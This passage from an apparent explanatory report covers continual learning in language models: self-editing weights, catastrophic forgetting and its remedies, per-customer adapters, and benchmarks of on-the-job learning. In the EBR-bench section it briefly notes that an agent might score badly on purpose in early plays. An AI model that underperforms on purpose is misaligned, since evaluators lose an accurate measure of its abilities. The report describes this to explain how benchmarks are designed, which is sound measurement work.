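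The base model, which has 7 billion weights, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training directly on a passage raised this only to 33.5%. Adding the model's self-edits raised it to 39.7% before the outer loop and 47.0% after, slightly better than the 46.3% it reached with material from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. When the model learned 200 passages together, SEAL reached 43.8%. Rewriting a text before training on it helps, and a model can learn to rewrite texts more usefully.

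Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Each self-edit specified how to vary the examples, such as by rotating or resizing them, and set training options such as the learning rate. The success rate was 72.5% (29 out of 40), up from 20% without the outer loop. But the test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

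The outer loop needs passages that come with questions and answers. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so testing the 250 self-edits in a round one at a time would take two to three hours. Once the model has learned to write self-edits, it can write them for new passages without questions, but then there is no test of whether an update worked. Performance on earlier passages also fell gradually as the model learned new ones.

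### Models that edit their own weights

SEAL changes the weights by gradient descent. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program. In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues showed in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model with 27 billion weights can write such a program and improve itself without gradients.

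The model had its graded answers to mathematics problems and access to its own weights through Python. In each session, it could run code up to 200 times and use 20 forward passes, each of which could answer many practice problems or show the model its own activations. The software blocked gradients and other training tools. The model could compare the edited and original weights on the same problems. The software then tested the edit once on problems the model hadn't seen, and the model decided whether to submit or withdraw it.

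Many of the original model's answers ran out of tokens before they finished, sometimes because the model repeated one sentence hundreds of times. In its most successful session, the model added 0.5 to a setting that controls how quickly 48 of its layers lose earlier information. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The share of unfinished answers fell by about as much, from 33.6% to 26.1%, so the model probably improved by finishing more answers rather than by learning new mathematics. The improvement is still useful, and it adds no computation to later answers.

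Fan and colleagues report eight sessions of this kind. The model withdrew in five of them and submitted edits in three, which scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The first was not a statistically significant improvement. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits didn't build on each other. Fan and colleagues describe the model in use as only getting better over the eight sessions, because each submitted edit replaced the one before. But three unrelated edits will appear in rising order one time in six, and in the reverse order these three would have taken the model in use from 63.8% down to 57.8%.

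In another experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one table of weights with noise, which reduced a copy's accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty table and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy on new problems to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair also worked on tasks with images, although the model had tested it only on text. Smaller models in the same family did much worse on both kinds of task. The one with 2 billion weights made no edits, while those with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights.

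During a session, the model that does the editing changes only a copy of itself, so this is another form of training one copy while another works. The method also depends on problems with known answers. To edit itself after a week of ordinary office work, a model would need some other way to tell whether an edit had helped.

### Separate weights for each customer

Any of these methods could give each customer a different model, and adapters make the storage affordable. If an adapter for a model with 8 billion weights takes up 1% of the model's 16 gigabytes, a million adapters would need 160 terabytes, plus one copy of the shared model.

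Training and testing are harder to share. Every customer's adapter needs its own gradient steps and its own tests. If Cursor kept a separate model for each of 1,000 organisations and updated them all every five hours, it would have to run its tests about 4,800 times a day. It could also be unclear whether an earlier approval still covers each changed model.

As with a Cartridge, the cost is easier to justify if a customer asks many questions about the same material. Engram, a company whose founders include the researchers behind Cartridges, trains models on its customers' information. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram's work with the legal AI company Harvey combines knowledge in a model's parameters with notes and document search, and the cost of preparation is spread across later queries. If preparing a collection costs as much as reading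 it 200 times, that cost is recovered after roughly 200 questions that would otherwise require reading it all. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Engram had raised $98 million and had early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and Harvey. The startup Noeri, which announced $110 million in funding in November, also offers companies AI that learns from their own work. Noeri promises upgrades to "tools & models" on its website, *The plural of intelligence*, but doesn't explain there whether the weights change while a model is in service.

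Separate weights also help with privacy. Experiments with SEAL and self-distillation show that after training on a text, a model can answer questions about it without having it in the prompt. If the text were a confidential contract and the weights were shared, another user might be able to learn its terms by asking. Cursor's method carries less of this risk because it trains on reactions to the model's own output, not on documents. But that output can contain a customer's code, and rewarding an accepted edit makes the model more likely to produce that exact text again.

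An adapter that serves only one company keeps this information away from other companies. Engram goes further in a press release carried by KBEW 98 Country, claiming that companies own the intelligence they build and that no model provider can extract it. But ownership doesn't limit what each employee can learn from the model. If the training data includes salary records, any employee with access to the model might extract them. A document search can check each person's permissions before it opens a file, but a model can't reliably do this for facts in its weights.

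Deleting information is difficult too. If a client asks a law firm to erase the client's files, the firm can delete the documents and any notes about them, but it can't edit the information out of an adapter by hand. The safest solution is to train a new adapter from the original model without those files. If the old adapter had learned from every working day for a year, the firm would have to have kept a year of training data.

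## Why live updates damage a model, and the remedies

Further training can easily erase things the developer wanted a model to keep, even though deliberately removing a client's files from its weights is hard. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks in 1989. Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, where a network becomes worse at learning anything new. Developers who update a model's weights while it is in service have to prevent both problems.

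### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and calculates

output = *w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂

Both weights start at 1, and the model correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). The developer then trains it on a new example, the input (1, 0) with the right answer 3. The model initially answers 1. Since *x*₂ is zero, the gradient for *w*₂ is also zero, so training changes only *w*₁, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4.

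The model could have fit both examples, since the weights (3, −1) give 3 on the new input and 3 − 1 = 2 on the old one. Training didn't find them because the loss on the new example doesn't depend on the old answer. Both examples use *w*₁, so the change that corrected the new one spoiled the old one, an effect called interference.

The developer can prevent this damage by replaying the old example after each step on the new one. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.25, the first step on the new example moves the weights to (2, 1), and the step on the old example moves them to (1.5, 0.5). A second round moves them to (1.875, 0.125). Each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance to (3, −1), so after 20 rounds both weights are within 0.01 of those values.

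Some new examples do no damage even without replay. If the new input had been (1, −1) with the right answer 4, training would have raised *w*₁ and lowered *w*₂ by the same amount. Their sum, which is the model's answer to the old example, would have stayed at 2. So interference depends on how much the examples overlap.

A model can also run out of capacity. A third example, the input (0, 1) with the right answer 2, would require *w*₂ to be 2, and no pair of weights fits all three examples. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and Qiu, 2026) found something similar in small language models. Replay nearly eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity, but models already near capacity had to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new.

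### What language models lose

Large networks usually have spare capacity. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) points out that many settings of the weights do equally well on a task, so there is probably a good solution to the new task close to the solution for the old one. But size alone doesn't prevent forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found the same pattern of forgetting in models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights.

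The losses can be hard to notice. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual learning for large models, describes forgetting in them as a gradual loss of particular abilities rather than the sudden collapse seen in small networks. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, most of the loss was in tasks that required the model to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution, or to refuse a harmful request. Scores on multiple-choice tests fell much less. The model may therefore still have some of the knowledge it seems to have lost, but be worse at using it.

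*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to tokens that never appear in the new data. Each training step makes the correct token more probable and all the others less probable. If a developer trains a model on English contracts, Chinese characters are never the correct token, so every step lowers their probability.

Each push is tiny, but Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent, divides a weight's gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant, ε. If the gradient is 0.0001 at every step and ε is almost zero, the result is about 1, so the step is full-sized. With ε at 0.01, the result is about 0.01. Raising ε for the output layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, with models of up to 12 billion weights, and the models learned the new material just as well. The fix is simple, but it has to be in place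 during training, since correcting the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5% of what was lost.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can lose the ability to learn even if it remembers everything it needs. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) demonstrated this with pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network had to learn thousands of tasks, one after another. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. For each one, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and was then tested on 200 others.

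The tasks were equally hard on average, and each test covered only the pair the network had just studied. Falling scores therefore meant the network was learning less well, not that it had forgotten earlier pairs. On early tasks it classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network (one with no hidden layers) or worse. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

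Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk on a floor that didn't change. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. In reinforcement learning, the data changes whenever the agent's behaviour does, so a network can lose plasticity even when its environment stays the same.

Many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning they almost always output zero. A common kind of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. If training makes the total negative for every input, the unit's gradient is zero too, so gradient descent can't make it active again. Other units became near copies of each other, and the weights grew larger.

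Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing little-used units while ordinary training continues. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness, calculated as the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights that total 0.2 scores 0.02, while one with an output of 2 and weights that total 1.5 scores 3.
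2. At long intervals, it picks the least useful unit in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights. In one experiment, it replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates.
3. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's answers.
4. It protects the unit from replacement for a while, because a new unit scores zero until it has had time to learn.

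With continual backpropagation, the network kept its ability to learn through 5,000 image tasks. Simpler methods that keep the weights small also worked on these tasks, but not as well.

Language models can lose plasticity too. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on a series of languages and regularly tested how well they could learn Vietnamese. Models of every size eventually got worse at learning it. Larger models took longer to decline, but doubling a model's size less than doubled that time. Leading models are more than a thousand times bigger than the smallest of these, and they still respond well to post-training after trillions of tokens. The problem therefore hasn't yet stopped developers from improving them, though it would matter more for a model meant to keep learning for years.

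### Replaying old data

Replay, which means mixing old training data with the new, is the most reliable remedy for forgetting. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes a standard recipe for updating a pretrained model: raise the learning rate again, lower it gradually, and replay a small share of the old data. It reports that this recipe matches complete retraining on models of up to 10 billion weights.

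*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that a small amount of replay can prevent most forgetting. When a model with 7 billion weights learned a series of tasks without replay, its scores on earlier tasks fell by 13.93 points on average. They fell by 2.29 points when it replayed examples equal to 1% of the old data, and by 0.65 points at 10%. The model generated the replayed answers itself, which worked better than replaying the original answers.

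A developer may not have the old data, because another company trained the model or a customer asked for the data to be deleted. Marek and colleagues instead have the model generate text before the update, then replay that text during the update. This substitute works because a language model can produce text much like its training data. Replaying generated text also allows a higher learning rate, so the model can learn the new material in fewer steps.

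Replay takes more computation as a model gains experience. If each day's training included as much material from every earlier day as from the current one, training on day 365 would take 365 times as much computation as on day one. The developer could limit replay to a fixed share of each day's training, but by day 365 that share would have to cover 364 earlier days.

### Protecting important weights

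Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried to do without old data by making important weights harder to change. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

total loss = loss on new task + Σ (λ/2) × *F*ᵢ × (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²

Here *w*ᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after the old task, and *F*ᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the old answers depend on that weight. The developer chooses λ to set the importance of the old task. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the pull is stronger the further the weight has moved and the more the old answers depend on it.

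"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved those tasks but left the network unable to learn new ones properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it remembered the earlier tasks and learned the new ones. The method also enabled one network to learn several Atari games in turn, although that system also used stored experience within each game.

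The two-weight example shows where the method can fail. Both weights mattered equally to the old answer, so let *F* be 1 for each, and let λ be 2. The total loss is then

(*w*₁ − 3)² + (*w*₁ − 1)² + (*w*₂ − 1)²

This is lowest at (2, 1), where the model answers 2 on the new example instead of 3, and 3 on the old one instead of 2. Weights of (3, −1) would get both right. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the old answer unchanged. A penalty on (change in *w*₁ + change in *w*₂)² would solve the problem, but a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs of weights to keep track of.

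### Changing fewer weights

Developers can also limit the damage by training only an adapter, the small add-on that *CLaaS* uses for its live updates. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), a model trained on 20 billion tokens of code scored 0.617 on tests of its earlier abilities when only an adapter changed, and 0.545 when all the weights did. When the model was trained on mathematics instead, the two scores were almost the same.

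As the paper's title suggests, adapters can also learn less. They are small, so a model that keeps learning may exceed their capacity. They also don't guarantee retention. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that an adapter trained with a high learning rate can cause more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. A developer can give every task its own adapter and keep the original model intact, but the software then has to select the right adapter for each request.

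Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, change even fewer weights at a time. They replaced part of one layer in a language model with a memory of one million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. For each token, the model reads only a few of these slots. Some slots help with general matters such as grammar, so changing them would damage many answers. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text seldom uses. It scores each slot as

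share of the new batch's reads × ln[(*B* + 1)/(*b* + 1)]

where *B* is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and *b* is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot with 2% of the new reads that also appears in all 1,000 batches scores 0.02 × ln(1,001/1,001) = 0. One with the same share that appears in only nine batches scores 0.02 × ln(1,001/10) ≈ 0.09. Training changes the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves the rest of the model alone.

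In one experiment, researchers taught 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, to models with about 1.3 billion weights. The models' score on a separate set of questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with an adapter and 11% with sparse memory. The models with sparse memory learned the new facts at least as well as the others.

This approach reduces overlap between old and new learning most directly. But the experiments covered only facts, which may be easier to keep apart than skills. A skill such as writing clearly affects almost every answer, so it may not fit into 500 rarely used slots. The approach also requires memory layers, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models after pretraining and also reports little forgetting.

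### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. With reinforcement learning (RL), performance on older tests hardly changed as the models improved at the new tasks. With supervised fine-tuning, the models reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more of their earlier ability.

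Their explanation is that RL starts from answers the model already gives. In a small experiment, a network had to say whether a picture showed an even or an odd digit, and any even digit counted as correct if the picture showed an even one. Suppose the network sees a 4 and answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with probability 0.1 and an odd digit otherwise. RL mostly strengthens "4", because the network already gives that answer often. Supervised fine-tuning might use "0" as the label, which is also correct but requires a much bigger change to the network.

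They measured this change by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probabilities. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small experiment and 71% in the language models. When they chose labels for supervised fine-tuning that kept the change as small as possible, the model forgot even less than with RL. So RL seems to cause less forgetting because it tends to make small changes to the model's behaviour, even without an explicit constraint. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting, and that RL also preserves more of the model's internal circuits while learning more slowly.

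Several papers from 2026 challenge the conclusion that RL largely avoids forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier tests used old datasets that the models had probably seen in pretraining. They trained a 4-billion-weight model on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table compares the model's average accuracy when tested on each task just after learning it with its average accuracy on all five tasks at the end. GRPO and GSPO in the table are widely used RL algorithms.

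| Method | Just after learning each task | At the end | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO (Luo and colleagues' method) | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

RL caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it still caused a lot. CPO is a form of RL that finds the weights that changed most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them. Like elastic weight consolidation, it needs no data from those tasks, and here it prevented most of the forgetting.

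A model can also forget earlier solutions during a single RL run on a fixed set of problems. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, explain that a problem stops providing a training signal once all the model's attempts at it succeed, because every score then equals the average. Training then shifts to other problems, and nothing maintains the old solution. To isolate the effect of this shift, they saved the successful answers from RL runs and trained new models on them, either in their original order or shuffled. A model with 3 billion weights solved 53.2% of coding problems when trained in the original order and 57.0% when trained on the shuffled answers. The original order led to more forgetting in all six comparisons, though it gave the better final score in two.

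This matters for a deployed model because users' work also arrives in order, so a developer can't mix later sessions into current training. Replaying past successes during RL reduced the forgetting, and final scores were about as good or better.

Joshi and colleagues dispute the claim that supervised fine-tuning causes severe forgetting. They found that earlier experiments often used a high learning rate because it gave the best score on the new task. On tool use, a model trained with a lower rate and smaller batches scored about one point lower on the new task but about nine points higher on older ones. With settings chosen for both new and older tasks, supervised fine-tuning did about as well as self-distillation on science and tool use. On law questions, self-distillation still did better, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4 elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

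Their result makes supervised fine-tuning look better, but a developer has to find the right settings by testing the model's old abilities. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign during training, such as how far the weights had moved, and didn't find one. Three of the tests led to the same choice of settings as all nine, so the search needs less testing. A service that updates every few hours would still have to keep testing, because settings that suit this week's data may not suit next week's.

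### How the brain avoids the problem

People forget too, but usually gradually, according to Transformer. In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids interference by learning at two speeds, a theory now called complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap little. The cortex, which holds general knowledge, learns slowly. The hippocampus replays its memories to the cortex over days or years, mixed with other experience, and the cortex gradually absorbs them without losing what it already knows.

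The three researchers illustrated this with a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They then taught it about penguins, birds that swim instead of flying. Training on penguins alone damaged its knowledge of other animals. When they mixed penguins with the old examples, the network learned about penguins more slowly but lost little of what it already knew. The theory also fits patients with a damaged hippocampus, who struggle to form new memories of events but keep many old ones.

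The brain also seems to protect important connections directly, which inspired elastic weight consolidation. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite experiments in which some connections between mice's brain cells grew as the mice learned a new skill. The enlarged connections lasted for months while the mice learned other things. When researchers selectively erased those connections, the mice lost the skill.

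A language model with a notes file and nightly training divides learning in a similar way. It can write down a new fact at once and use it through the context window, while nightly training mixes the day's experience with older material. The comparison supports learning at two speeds, but it doesn't support freezing the weights, because the hippocampus also stores memories by changing connections, the brain's equivalent of weights. The brain makes these changes immediately but keeps them away from most of what it knows, which is closer to sparse memory than to a notes file.

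### Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable

Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable". His view rests on the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but the published experiments on that method don't test whether it prevents forgetting. The ImageNet experiments tested the network only on the current pair of classes. In another experiment, the network learned 100 image classes, five at a time, but kept training on all the old ones, which amounts to complete replay.

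Continual backpropagation avoids extra damage by replacing only units that the network hardly uses, but ordinary gradient steps still change the rest. In the two-weight model, both weights are in use, so it would replace nothing, and training on the new example would still spoil the old answer. Sutton's proposal to learn a separate learning rate for each weight could help more, because a low rate would protect an important weight. In this model, though, a low rate alone would only delay the damage, since *w*₁ is the only weight that the new example can change. An agent would also need replay, or some way to represent the two examples separately.

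As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published evidence that a remedy works at the scale of leading models. The remedies above worked in models of up to 14 billion weights, while the largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion. *Thomson* is about continual learning in large models, but it treats forgetting as something for developers to measure and control throughout training. Cursor's published results on Composer don't show how well old abilities survive months of live updates.

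A convincing demonstration would update a leading model over months of new work and show that it kept its old abilities and could still learn as quickly as a fresh copy. The updates would also have to cost much less than retraining. Developers can already prevent most forgetting by keeping all the old data and training on it together with the new, but this would get more expensive each day for a model that learned from its daily work.

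## Whether current systems improve with experience

The leading language models have frozen weights, so agents built on them can learn on the job only through their context and notes. Several benchmarks from 2026 test how well they do this. In July, the research group Epoch AI found that leading models did not get better at a board game by playing it repeatedly. By October, newer models were improving with practice, though even the best results so far are modest.

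### Separating learning from ability

To measure how much an agent has learned on the job, researchers run the same system twice on the same tasks, once with its earlier experience and once with its memory cleared before each task. The difference between the two scores is the gain from experience. A single run isn't enough to measure this, because an agent with a high score might have done just as well on its first day, and a score that rises during the run may only reflect easier tasks later on.

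Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide this difference by the room the system had for improvement:

normalised gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

Suppose system A scores 80 out of 100 without experience and 84 with it, while system B goes from 40 to 64. A has the higher score either way, but its normalised gain is 4/20 = 20%, and B's is 24/60 = 40%. A company that needs good work right away should choose A. If B kept improving, it might be the better choice for a job that lasts years.

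Asawa and colleagues found a similar pair when they gave two models a notepad. GPT-5.4 had a normalised score of 8.0% and a gain of 7.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% and gained 18.2%. Only the difference in gains is larger than the margin of error.

The test also needs tasks with something to learn. If an agent answers a chemistry question and then a question about Roman law, a gain of zero is little evidence about its ability to learn. Asawa and colleagues require the tasks in a sequence to share some structure that the model can't know from training, can discover from feedback and can use later. In one of their sequences, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It is allowed 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share it doesn't use. An agent that needs 12 queries scores 20%. If it works out the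 naming system and then needs only 3, it scores 80%. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so the agent also has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls the relations between tasks more directly. It arranges coding, research and reasoning tasks into sequences in which a later task can reuse part of the solution, some evidence or a way of working from an earlier one, and compares these with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee such reuse. The controlled sequences distinguished good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the ordinary sequences, which hardly distinguished them. On ordinary sequences and on new tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent perform worse.

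*PATH-Bench* (2026) measures the relations between tasks instead of designing them. It shows a frozen model one solved task as an example and records how much this helps with another. If the example raises the success rate on the second task from 50% to 70%, experience with the first task should help with the second. The second may not help with the first, so each pair is tested in both directions. This makes the order of tasks part of the experiment, whereas a random order can hide where one task helps or interferes with another.

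### Keeping everything or keeping notes

*Continual Learning Bench* covers six kinds of work: software engineering, database queries, disease forecasting, radio monitoring, sales forecasting and poker. Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory system, five times each. One of the simplest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, did best, with a gain of 25.4%. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, lists this gain as 24.1% on its leaderboard, the same as for that model in Claude Code.

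Dedicated memory systems did no better than keeping the model's history. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% when it kept its history, at a cost of $18.40 per run. With ACE, which keeps and edits a file of advice, it gained 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run. With Mem0, which extracts facts from past work and retrieves the ten most relevant, the gain was about the same as with the history, at 20.2%.

Keeping everything may stop being an advantage in longer jobs. The benchmark's sequences contain tens of tasks, so most of the history can fit in the context window. The history of a year's work would not fit, and the agent would have to choose what to keep. The benchmark therefore shows that current methods of choosing are poor, but not that an agent can do without choosing.

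The gains were also uneven. The leading system improved clearly at sales forecasting and radio monitoring. In the radio task, the agent reports which channels are occupied, including those whose transmitters are temporarily silent, so much of the improvement comes from remembering earlier signals. In the database task, experience mainly prevented complete failures. There was almost no gain in disease studies, software engineering or poker. Domain experts had judged that the disease studies contained something to learn, but spurious correlations seem to have misled every system.

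Asawa and colleagues also tested how agents responded when conditions changed. They used the gain on the first task after each change to measure how well old lessons carried over, and the gain on the tasks that followed to measure how quickly the agent learned new ones. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at carrying lessons over but slower to adapt. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost the opposite pattern, with practically no benefit from old lessons immediately after a change. Across systems, a common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback that the answers were wrong.

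### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI's benchmark, EBR-bench, uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies. Each playthrough of the part Epoch uses takes an experienced human player two to four hours and offers up to 21 objectives.

At the launch on 1 July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported results from runs of 10 or 30 plays of the game. The agents had the rulebook, could take notes and knew that only the last fifth of their plays would count. Over 30 plays, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than older models from the same companies, but only because their scores were higher from the start.

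The agents made the same tactical mistakes throughout. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to damage and gets about 15 rounds a day. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1 and got fewer than 8 rounds, while random play loses 3.5. The agents also explored too little. There are 32 basic types of deck, and the best can achieve perhaps twice as much as the worst, yet every model used a single type for at least half of its practice plays. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so those agents had trouble applying good advice as well as discovering it, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

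Epoch has since changed how it measures learning. Comparing an agent's first and last plays could exaggerate its improvement, because an agent that treats its first plays as practice may score badly on purpose. Epoch now compares a run of ten plays with a separate run of two, in which the agent has to score well immediately, and counts the better of the last two plays in each run. The agent can still take notes during the short run, so the comparison measures the value of eight extra plays, not of memory as a whole.

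Newer models have improved more with experience. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page, learning scores for the models available in July were still negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten plays than with two, a gain of nearly a quarter of the maximum, and other leading models gained two to three. Epoch also found that more capable models took better notes.

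GPT-6 Astra's results illustrate why a model's score and its improvement with practice need to be measured separately. According to Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou, Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential, and the best human player used it too. A perfect score doesn't show how much practice contributed, since a model could recognize the card's potential the first time it plays. Epoch banned the card in September because it lets players skip much of the strategy. The public charts now show only scores, and Epoch analyses most of its learning experiments internally.

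Generality Labs, an outside auditor, found that agents in an early version of the benchmark left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. It recommended making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. EBR-bench therefore tests what agents do with little help, and a company that designed a good notes system might get more out of the same model. More practice alone seems less promising. Epoch tried runs of 18 plays but dropped them because the extra plays had little effect.

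ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, measures learning by counting the actions a system takes to complete each level. On the levels it completed, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. So at least one current model can learn efficiently within a single environment. The action count doesn't measure whether the model would remember the lessons in a later session.

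### Getting there faster without getting further

Experience can save time even if the final result is no better. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested this on machine-learning tasks such as forecasting traffic or finding an equation that fits some data. They gave an agent sequences of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes for each task. One copy of the agent kept its conversation, files and code from earlier tasks, while another started each task from scratch.

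The search score measures speed and quality together. It is the average, over the whole 30 minutes, of the score of the best solution found so far, counting zero until there is one. Suppose the experienced agent finds a solution worth 80 points after 6 minutes, and the fresh one finds an equally good solution after 12. Their search scores are 80 × 24/30 = 64 and 80 × 18/30 = 48, so experience has raised the search score by 16 points without changing the final score.

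The table shows the results for five models.

| Model | Final score without experience | Change in final score | Change in search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

All five models searched faster with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with much better solutions. On average, the experienced agents led by 24 points a quarter of the way to the deadline and by 1.2 at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from producing a working first solution sooner. When Qin and colleagues adjusted for the time and quality of that first solution, no model kept an advantage. They ran most comparisons only once, and in three repeats with GPT-5.6-Sol the change in search score varied by up to 7 points, so the smaller differences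 are uncertain.

In another experiment, the agents started each task from scratch but received written lessons, either from related tasks or from an unrelated sequence. The relevant lessons gave Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol better first solutions than the irrelevant ones did, but lowered their search scores. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of lesson improved the final result by similar amounts compared with no lessons. Some of the benefit of notes may therefore come from general advice on how to work rather than knowledge of the particular task. A test that compares notes only with no notes would not show this.

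*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. It has 120 sequences of five assignments, written by professionals for 89 roles. In one, an engineer reviews possible fixes for a chip, tests them, applies them and writes a notice for customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments when it could revise a failed attempt once, and completed 28 of the 120 sequences.

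The published runs did not include a copy of the system with its memory cleared, so these scores do not measure how much it gained from experience. The drop across a sequence is also hard to interpret. The median system passed the first assignment in 62.5% of sequences and all five in 8.3%, but an agent with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would pass all five in only about 9.5% of sequences (0.625⁵ ≈ 0.095). The later assignments also have longer checklists, so an agent could be learning a good deal and still show this drop.

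### Different changes need different methods

All of these tests used models with frozen weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, also includes methods that update the weights. It compares eight methods, mostly on one model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights:

- GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, tests the variants and keeps the best. ACE edits its file of advice entry by entry.
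- SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. SDFT, a form of self-distillation, also pulls the model towards the answers of its own previous version.
- GRPO is an RL method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The paper's version of SDPO trains on better and worse answers written by the model's previous version.
- The last two are Cartridges, with a new one for each stage, and In-place TTT, whose changes to the weights last for only one input.

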